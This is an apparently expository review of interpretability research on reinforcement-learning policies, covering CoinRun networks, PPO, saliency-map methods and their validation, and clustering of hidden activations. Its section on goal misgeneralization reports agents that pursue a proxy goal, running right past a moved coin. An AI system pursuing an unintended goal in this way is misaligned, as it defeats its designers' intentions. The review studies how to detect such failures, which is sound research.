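# Looking inside reinforcement-learning policies: hidden-layer methods beyond input saliency maps, and how well they have been tested

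## What a trained policy contains and what counts as evidence about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. It occasionally receives a reward, a number that the task's designer has assigned to certain outcomes, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, training adjusts a neural network that computes the policy, a function from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Many such networks also compute a value function, which estimates the future reward the agent will collect from its present state. Training sets the network's weights but doesn't label them, so research on the interpretability of policies tries to work out what the numbers computed between observation and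 action represent and what they do.

Much of this research uses video games, where an experimenter can collect as much data as needed and change any part of the world. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that comes up repeatedly in this work. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies, saws and pits to reach the only reward, a single coin at the far right.

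CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated: a program draws the layout and obstacles at random, within rules, from a seed number, to stop agents from memorizing routes. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, made CoinRun one of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, saw the same pattern in CoinRun. Agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones, while agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99% of both. An agent that cannot rely on a memorized route has to tell enemies from coins, so its network must contain something that makes this distinction, which interpretability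 methods can look for.

### One frame through the network

The CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues built is small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is 12,288 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 64 by 64 frame. The first layer is convolutional. A filter takes a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies its 147 numbers by 147 weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is called an activation. The same filter moves across the whole frame, producing a grid of activations called a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel that responds to a certain edge on the left of the screen also responds to that edge on the right. The first layer has 16 channels.

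A pooling step then merges each two-by-two block of activations into one, which halves the grid's height and width. The second and third convolutional layers have 32 channels each, with filters that cover a 5 by 5 patch of every channel in the layer below. By the third layer, one activation depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the original frame, which is large enough to contain a whole enemy. Hilton and colleagues found the clearest object detectors in this layer. Two more convolutional layers follow, with more pooling, and then two dense layers of 256 and 512 units, where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

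The last layer outputs ten numbers. One is the value estimate. As the coin is the only source of reward, this amounts to the probability that the agent will reach the coin, discounted a little for each time step of delay. The other nine are scores, or logits, one for each action in this version of the game. The network turns the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

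If the score for "jump right" is one point higher than the score for "right", the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose "jump right" as "right". The program draws the next action at random from these probabilities, the game advances one step, and the next frame goes into the network.

A network with these two kinds of output is called an actor-critic network, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. In this one, they share every layer but the last. The design descends from a larger network that *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) used for agents that play many games, and researchers still train close relatives of it. One in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) has 4,416,720 parameters, of which 3,855 are in the layer that outputs its action scores. Nearly all of the computation therefore happens in layers that don't output the action scores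 directly.

Reward shapes those layers only indirectly. After a stretch of play, a policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction of the average of ∇ log π(a | s) · A, where the advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted. In its simplest form, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The CoinRun agents here all learned by a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to reuse each batch of play for several updates without changing the policy too abruptly. PPO takes the ratio ρ of an action's new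 probability to its old one and maximizes the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε at 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than before. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39. When actor and critic share layers, the same update also trains the critic, by squared error. None of these terms refers to enemies or coins, so if a channel comes to detect enemies, it does so because that made the outputs better.

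The network described so far has no memory, which can cause failures. In one that Hilton and colleagues analyzed, a moving enemy covered a saw for a moment while the agent was in mid-air. Nothing in the network's input then indicated that the saw was there, and the agent drifted too far right and hit it. A recurrent policy can avoid this kind of mistake because it carries a hidden state h from one time step to the next. It computes the new state from the old one and the current observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), so two identical frames can lead to different actions. Espeholt and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which convolutional layers are followed by a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which has learned gates that control what it keeps, and then by the outputs. But Cobbe and colleagues found that recurrent and non-recurrent policies did about equally well on the standard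 Procgen games.

### Why behaviour in training is not enough

Watching the agent play, without looking inside the policy, may not be enough to determine what it is doing. Good play in training may fit more than one description of what the agent is doing, and those descriptions can imply different behavior later.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared pits, but it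 generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that gets stuck or dies in the new levels has instead lost its capabilities, which is a different kind of failure.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through a level. In the first, a goal-directed agent with some unknown goal produced the path. In the second, an arbitrary rule mapping observations to actions produced it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. They could compute this only in a small grid world, so for CoinRun they judged the agent's behaviour more informally.

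An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident, so raw success rates can mislead about how thoroughly it ignores the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agent misgeneralized a little less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have attracted the agent slightly. The failure is easy to reduce if one knows about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels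 was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere.

The actor and the critic went wrong in different ways. Across 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. The value estimate thus tracked the wall while the policy moved right regardless, even though the two share a convolutional network. A finding about such a network's value estimate may therefore not apply to its choice of actions.

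Those findings came from changing the game and watching the agent's behaviour, without using its hidden units, but someone had to suspect the right alternative first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training alone will not reliably expose the problem. Suppose that levels where the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour make up a share α of training, that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops within ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass as near-optimal. The paper's remedy is an adversary that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This made agents more robust, though not in every case, and it requires access before deployment to levels that distinguish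 the two goals. When nobody has those levels or knows which they are, examining the network's internals is one of the few remaining ways to detect the problem.

Few studies of reinforcement-learning policies examine hidden layers, even now. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted three that visualize a network's hidden representations, 32 on saliency maps (heatmaps over the input), and 88 that express the policy in a readable form such as a decision tree. Three is an undercount because Saulières classifies the study by Hilton and colleagues under saliency maps, but the proportions are probably about right.

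### Four kinds of evidence

Finding a detector for something also doesn't show that the agent has it as a goal. Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their network that responds strongly to coins, but the agent that ran past the coin had a similar network and played a nearly identical game. The conclusions a researcher can draw about a hidden unit depend on what they did to it. For example, suppose that channel 12 in the third convolutional layer of a CoinRun network seems to detect enemies.

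**Correlational evidence** comes from observing the network without changing anything inside it. Saliency maps and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a layer's activations, both give this kind of evidence. The researcher might also run 5,000 frames through the network and find that channel 12 is active in 94% of the frames that contain an enemy and in 3% of the rest. However, every enemy in CoinRun has a white trail, and the channel may be responding to the trail. Later layers also may not use the channel, in which case it would have no effect on what the agent does, even if it matched enemies perfectly.

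A **necessity test** removes the representation and checks whether the behaviour that it should support disappears. Here the researcher ablates channel 12 by fixing it at its average value, then lets the agent play 10,000 levels. Deaths from enemies rise from 0.2% of levels to 6%, while deaths from saws don't change. The unchanged saw deaths matter as much as the rise in enemy deaths, because general damage to the network would have increased both. Hilton and colleagues ran a real test of this sort by editing their network's weights to block a feature that responded to saws. Failures due to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and failures due to enemies hardly changed. However, when they made saws invisible to the unedited network, failures due to saws reached 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. Such backups also make a negative result hard to interpret,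 because a network can regularly use a channel and still perform well without it.

Even a clean removal doesn't show what the channel represents. Channel 12 might encode "enemy here", "white streak here", or something closer to "jump now". A **directed intervention** writes a chosen value into the representation and checks whether behaviour changes as the proposed meaning implies. For example, the researcher takes a frame of empty ground and sets channel 12, at the grid position just ahead of the agent, to its normal level when an enemy stands there. If the channel encodes the positions of enemies, the probability of a jump should rise and the value estimate should drop. The same activation written well behind the agent should have little effect. A large enough change to almost any channel might make the agent jump, so the researcher also has to show that equally large changes to other channels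 do not have the same effect. Common ways of making such changes include activation patching, which copies in activations from another run, and adding a fixed steering vector to a layer.

A **mechanistic account** explains how the weights produce the representation and turn it into action, and it makes predictions that someone has tested. For channel 12, the account might be that its filter adds up two channels from the layer below, one that responds to white streaks and one that responds to rounded dark shapes, and that neither is enough by itself to activate channel 12. Later layers then pass its activity on to the scores for the jumping actions. If this is right, a white streak painted on bare ground should not cause a jump, and cutting the connection from the streak channel should leave the agent running into enemies. If either prediction fails, the account is wrong or incomplete, however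 well the channel did on the earlier tests. An account may also cover only part of the process, such as how the network detects an enemy but not how the detection leads to a jump.

These four kinds of evidence do not form a strict hierarchy. If channel 20 duplicates channel 12, writing to channel 12 could make the agent jump even though removing it changes nothing. Channel 12 would then pass the directed intervention but fail the necessity test. Each kind of evidence also holds only for the conditions tested. In levels where the coin is always beside the end wall, a channel that responds to the wall can give the same readings as one that responds to the coin.

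## What a heatmap over the input can and cannot establish

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affects one of the network's outputs. For a policy, that output can be one action's score, all the actions' scores together, or the value estimate, and the choice can lead to quite different maps of the same frame. Saliency methods also differ in what they count as an effect.

### Four ways to compute a map

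A **gradient map**, or Jacobian map, scores each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) brought this technique from image classifiers to game agents, with separate maps for the value of a state and for the advantage of each action.

A derivative only describes very small changes, so it can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real one:

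IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the average gradient is ½ and x has moved by 2, so x gets a score of 1, the full change in f.

A **perturbation map** comes from damaging part of the frame and running the network again. The best-known version for game agents is in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), which blurs one spot at a time:

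Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here I_t is the current frame, A is the same frame after a Gaussian blur of width σ_A = 3, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is a smooth bump centred on position (i, j), with a variance of 25, so the result is blurred near (i, j) and untouched further away. If the ball is at that spot, its outline smears and the network has less information about where it is. The spot's score is

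S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I_1:t) − π_u(I′_1:t)‖²

where π_u is the list of action scores before the softmax, and I′ is the same sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. The critic's map uses the value estimate instead. Greydanus and colleagues computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an 80 by 80 frame means 256 blurred copies.

An **object map** scores whole objects in the input by removing each one. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward Q(s, a) from taking each action a in state s and choose the action with the highest estimate. The method finds each object by matching it to a stored picture and paints over it with the background colour. The object's score is w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a), where s_o is the state without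 the object, so a positive score means the network's estimate is higher with the object present. When 40 people judged whether such maps belonged to a short clip of Ms. Pac-Man they had just seen, they were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

**Attention maps** come from a component that designers build into the network before training. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, passed the agent's view through a bottleneck of repeated queries, so the weights on each location show what gets through. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, put a simpler attention layer after the convolutional layers. They drew each map by shading the patch of the frame behind each grid position in proportion to that position's weight, then compared the maps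 with eye-tracking records of human players. That comparison can show that the weights are high where people look, but not that later layers use the information the weights let through.

### A test with a planted feature

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents for which they already knew what the map should highlight. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness indicated an expert agent's most likely action. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert using these hints. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints, so they had to use the game itself. Both sets scored at or above human level in all three games, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart from the maps, where the hint pixels stood out for the agents that relied on them.

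Thirty-one students then watched a pair of these agents play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 48.4% said the hint-reliant agent had the more robust strategy and 35.5% chose the control agent. Afterwards, 25.8% chose the hint-reliant agent and 58.1% chose the control agent. The students were also asked what the hint-reliant agent mainly used to make its decisions. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the ball, and afterwards the same percentage said the hint pixels. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for part of the change, but it is unlikely to have led students to name the hint pixels.

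This is good evidence that a blur map can reveal reliance on a particular part of the screen. It was an easy case, though, because the hints stayed in one place, had no other role in the game and gave away the answer completely. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that it is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map. In the rest of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues infer the strategies of ordinary agents from maps. In Pong, for example, the map showed little sensitivity to anything but the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a memorized series of moves, but they didn't change the opponent to test this.

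### Two networks, one map

Suppose that a map is perfectly accurate about which pixels affect the output. There is still a limit on what it can reveal about hidden layers, which follows from a short argument:

1. Gradient and perturbation maps depend only on the network's input-output function, that is, on which outputs it gives for which inputs.
2. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden units.
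3. Such networks therefore have identical maps, and nothing in the map can show which of the two sets of hidden units is present.

Perturbation maps depend only on the function the network computes, because they come from running the network twice and comparing the outputs. The same is true of gradients, since a derivative is the limit of such comparisons. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers, but the chain rule guarantees the same answer for any set of layers that computes the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of any good method, since the credit an input deserves for an output shouldn't depend on how the network is built. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that without this property, the scores might reflect unimportant aspects of the model's structure. But people who study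 hidden layers want to understand that structure.

For the second premise, take the function y = x₁ + x₂, with inputs that are never negative, like pixel brightness. Network A has one hidden unit that holds the sum. Network B has two hidden units, one for each input, and adds them at the output.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) |
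| Output | y = h | y = h₁ + h₂ |
| Output when x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient for (x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Drop in output from occluding x₁, or x₂ | 3, or 2 | 3, or 2 |
| Output after deleting a hidden unit | 0 | 2 without h₁, 3 without h₂ |

Every measurement at the input gives the same result for both networks, including integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, which would give 3 and 2. The difference appears only when someone deletes a hidden unit. Network B still responds normally to x₂ without h₁, while network A doesn't respond to any input without h. Only B has a unit for x₁, and no measurement at the input could show this.

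The two networks do differ on negative inputs. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2, A outputs 1 and B outputs 3. The argument therefore holds only if the functions match on every input the mapping method uses, including the altered ones. Two policies could agree on every frame a game can produce and still respond differently to a blurred patch. Their maps would then differ, but only because of how the policies behave on frames that never occur in play.

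Heatmaps can still provide some evidence about hidden layers. If blurring an enemy changes the action scores, and the layers form a single chain, then the activations in every layer must have changed too, so each layer carries some information about that part of the frame. The map doesn't show how many channels carry this information or what they represent. Because a perturbation map is made by intervening on the input, it can support causal claims about the input, but it provides only correlational evidence about particular hidden units.

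### Maps that do use the network's insides

The argument does not apply to some methods, because they break its first premise. Attention maps display a quantity from inside the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of an output with respect to the channels of a convolutional layer, usually the last, and uses these gradients to weight the channels and merge them into one coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient, except that it sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses its own rules to distribute the output score back through the layers to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can give different maps for networks that compute the same function.

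When a method gives different heatmaps for networks with different internals, the difference is useful for studying hidden layers only if it reflects something meaningful about those internals. Grad-CAM merges hidden channels into one map, which discards the information about which channel contributed what. Attributing the output to hidden channels one at a time keeps that information. Some methods that use the network's structure also depend very little on what the network has learned.

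Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on image classifiers. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and checked how much the maps changed. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps of a bird still looked like the bird after the weights were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures.

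Looking at the maps would not have exposed this. The integrated gradients maps still showed the bird's outline after several rounds of randomization, although randomization scrambled the pattern of positive and negative scores almost at once.

The evidence against guided backpropagation is weaker than it once looked. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results on the random-weights test depend on the images. On images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test. That removes a reason to prefer one to the other, but it doesn't show that either explains what the hidden units do. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong about what they do.

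Heatmaps are also harder to interpret for policies with memory than for classifiers of single images. The agents in the study by Greydanus and colleagues received one frame at a time and had an LSTM layer, so they could get the ball's speed only from memory. The study blurred regions of only the latest frame. A region can therefore be dark on the map because the agent ignores it, or because the hidden state already holds what the agent needs from it. The second reason might explain why the Pong agent appears to ignore the approaching ball.

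### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the conclusions researchers had drawn from saliency maps of game agents. Of the 90 papers they surveyed, 11 used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these contained 46 claims. In all 46, researchers took the salient region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support.

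Two of those three involved changing the game. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent passed it by. They also turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent repeated its old strategy and failed to clear them. In the third case, maps suggested that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in further games it did mostly suffocate. Most of the other 43 claims were plausible but untested, such as the claim that an agent in a racing game pays attention to other cars only when they are directly ahead. Some were hard to test. One paper reported that its agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

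Atrey and colleagues then ran three tests of their own in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's state directly, so that the altered frames are ones that could occur in the game. For each test, they wrote down which concept was salient, what the agent had supposedly learned and what behaviour should result.

The Breakout test examined a well-known claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and digging a tunnel through the wall can trap the ball above it, where it breaks many bricks in a row. A map of the researchers' agent showed intense saliency at a tunnel, which fits the claim. If the claim is right, a tunnel on the other side of the screen should be salient too. The researchers mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together, but the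 pattern did not carry over in either case. When they slid the wall sideways instead, saliency at the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The map therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as on its being a tunnel.

The next test used Amidar, a maze game a little like Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Perhaps the agent was using the score to keep its place in a memorized route. The researchers altered the display in four ways, averaging over 50 samples of up to 1,000 time steps:

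- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but saliency on the score stayed close to normal. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but the p-values they report are below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is therefore better described as weak than as absent. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variance.

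The last test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become more salient as they got closer. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency on the object map ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. On the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were nearer in ordinary play (correlations from −0.191 to −0.320). But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.126), so someone who had only watched the blur maps would probably have been wrong about what caused the pattern.

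Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring, not explaining. A defender of the maps can reply that these experiments found errors in how people interpreted the maps, not in the maps themselves. In Amidar, for example, the map implied that the pixels showing the score affected the agent's choices, and the agent did play worse when the researchers altered them. But people had also assumed that the strength of saliency would track how much the behaviour changed, and it did not.

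A similar objection applies to the Breakout result. Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy should treat scenes with the same meaning alike, but nothing in training requires this. The filters of a convolutional layer need not be mirror-symmetric, and the dense layers that follow have separate weights for every position. If the agent had nearly always dug its tunnels on one side, it could easily have learned something about that side and nothing about tunnels in general. A saliency map that changes when the scene is mirrored would then accurately reflect a lopsided policy. Atrey and colleagues grant that an agent's concepts may be quite different from the ones people use to describe its game. Their test also measured saliency in the mirrored scenes but not where the agent sent the ball, which would be the most direct test of a claim about aiming.

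This reply is largely right, but it supports using a map only as a record of which pixels affect the output in one frame. The 40 explanations in the survey went well beyond that, to what the agent had learned and why it acted as it did, and those claims lose support. If "the agent aims at tunnels" and "the agent responds to gaps on this side of the screen" predict the same map of the original frame, the map cannot show which is correct. Researchers had to change the game to distinguish between them.

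### Scoring the maps themselves

Several groups have tried to measure a separate property, whether a map is accurate even about pixels. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) starts from a fault in the scores that earlier maps used. The blur score adds up changes over all the actions, so it mixes what matters to the chosen action with what matters to any other. In the paper's example, a chess position, the best move is for a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. White's queen has no part in this tactic, but removing it makes every move look worse, so the earlier methods marked it as important.

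Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities, Δp and K. Δp is the drop in the chosen action's probability when a feature is removed, with probabilities computed by a softmax over the Q values. Removing the queen lowers all the Q values by about the same amount, so the probabilities barely change and Δp is close to zero. K = 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the remaining actions have shifted relative to each other. K is small if the removal mostly reshuffles these alternatives. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

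Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, some with maps of the solution found by the chess program Stockfish. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with a SARFA map, 40.84% with a map based on the blur-style score, and 24.60% with a map based on the score that Iyer and colleagues used. Players did worse with two of the three kinds of map than with none, which suggests that people trust what a heatmap highlights even when it misleads them. But the study measured how well a map highlights what a human needs to see, and a map could do that well while misrepresenting Stockfish's computation.

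Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation methods without human participants. They used DQN agents for four Atari games and 1,000 states from each game. In the random-weights test, which they ran first, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended surprisingly little on the weights of the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Painting patches black instead of blurring them made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action did, which supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues.

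Their other test starts from a frame of all black or all random pixels and restores 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is accurate, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well throughout. SARFA was generally best at finding what affected the choice between actions, and simple occlusion was generally best at finding what affected the value of the state. When the test started from random pixels and measured the choice between actions, all the methods did poorly. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat every method in its initial configuration.

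Results also depended on how the input was altered. Occlusion with black patches did well when the test frame started out black and badly when it started out random. With grey patches the pattern reversed. Huber and colleagues conclude that a perturbation map mainly shows how sensitive an agent is to one type of perturbation. The same problem affects other fields. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that a method's score can depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them and which output is measured.

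Changing the game and watching the agent avoids some of these difficulties, and a study that did this provides the best recent evidence in favour of maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up LRP scores over whole objects and tracked the totals through training, for ten agents from each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, agents from two algorithms ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two, although some agents in the two groups had similar game scores. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the first group failed almost completely during training, while the second played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and part of the wall affected neither group. Three other saliency methods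 showed the same heavy reliance on bricks.

This test had a clear prediction, a control and a result in the agents' behaviour, while most of the claims in the 2019 survey had none of these. It supports the claim that some agents depend on how the bricks look in the input and others don't. We still don't know how the hidden layers of either group represent bricks, and the maps were not designed to show this.

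Researchers still interpret heatmaps without such tests. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels and concluded from Grad-CAM and LRP heatmaps that curiosity-driven agents focus on more meaningful regions, but did not check this by altering any regions. By contrast, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system for explaining agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. The system can consult feature-importance scores while drafting an explanation, but it can verify the draft only with methods that check their results against the policy's actual decisions, such as editing the game state.

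None of these evaluations could compare a map with a known account of what the agent computes, because no such account exists for a trained policy of any size. Maier and colleagues have built a possible test bed, a version of the Atari 2600 console through which gradients can flow. It exactly reproduces the memory and screen of an existing emulator on all 64 games they tried, and every step from joystick to pixel is known. So far they have shown only that gradient methods can run on it, and have not scored any of them. The known mechanism is also the console's, so a method that succeeds there would still need testing on a network that learned to play.

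## Finding candidate features in a hidden layer

An input heatmap cannot show which hidden units carry a piece of information, so researchers have to examine the activations to find out. There are too many to study one at a time, so the work usually starts with a search for candidate features. A candidate feature is part of a layer's activity together with a guess about what it represents. The part may be a single unit or channel, or a direction, which is a list of weights, one per channel. A direction's activation is the weighted sum of the channels' activations. A "one-hot" direction has one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so it picks out a single channel.

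### Plotting the last hidden layer

The oldest approach sorts game states rather than units. Mnih and colleagues used it in 2015 in their work on the DQN, and Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, developed it into a method. They let DQN agents play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 states. After compressing each list of 512 numbers to 50, they used an algorithm called t-SNE to place every state as a dot on a plane. t-SNE converts the distance between two states' activations into a similarity p_ij, which is high for close neighbours, and the distance between their dots into a similarity q_ij. It then moves the dots around to minimize

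Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

so that states with similar activations tend to end up close together. The researchers coloured the dots by quantities such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, looked at the frames behind them, and named the clusters by hand.

In Breakout, three clusters contained states where the agent was digging a tunnel on the left of the screen. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open. Zahavy and colleagues called this an option, the reinforcement-learning term for a sub-policy with its own starting and stopping conditions. A separate cluster contained states where a bug let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel, and the network gave these the same high values as states with a finished one. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine rescues divers, the clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked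 up a diver, but having a diver did not raise the value estimate.

The researchers changed nothing inside the networks, so these findings are all correlational. The pattern in Breakout doesn't require a sub-policy, because an agent that responds to each frame separately and always sends the ball towards a half-dug tunnel would produce the same path through the plot. Zahavy and colleagues credit the DQN's success to this hierarchical grouping of states, but they had no agent without the grouping for comparison. Successive frames of a game also look alike, so even a plot of the raw pixels might show clusters. The bug in Breakout is some evidence against this explanation, but a plot for an untrained network would have been a better check.

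Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, raise the same problem and test on Procgen, where the scenery changes from level to level. They applied t-SNE to about 25,000 CoinRun states from an ordinary PPO agent and saw no clear clusters. They then built a clustering module into the agent. A small network, trained with a loss much like the one t-SNE minimizes, maps the policy's features to a plane, and the module assigns each state to the nearest of eight learned points. The module trains along with the policy, which also receives the number of the current cluster.

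This produced clusters that people could describe. In the platform game Ninja, for instance, one cluster contained high jumps to a ledge and another the approach to the mushroom that ends the level. Fifteen people watched clips from three games and rated statements such as "The clips of each cluster match the given skill description". Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5, but no one rated shuffled clips for comparison. Pixel differences between frames in the same cluster provide better evidence. In Ninja, the average distance from a cluster's mean image was 141.50 for the trained agent and 87.61 for an untrained one, so the trained agent's clusters did not simply group frames that looked alike. The difference was much smaller in the cave game Jumper, at 110.29 against 104.57.

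Much of the clustering may come from the module. Zhang and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning produces the clusters by itself, but their plot of the ordinary agent is evidence against this, and they note that the added losses make the clusters denser in the policy's features too.

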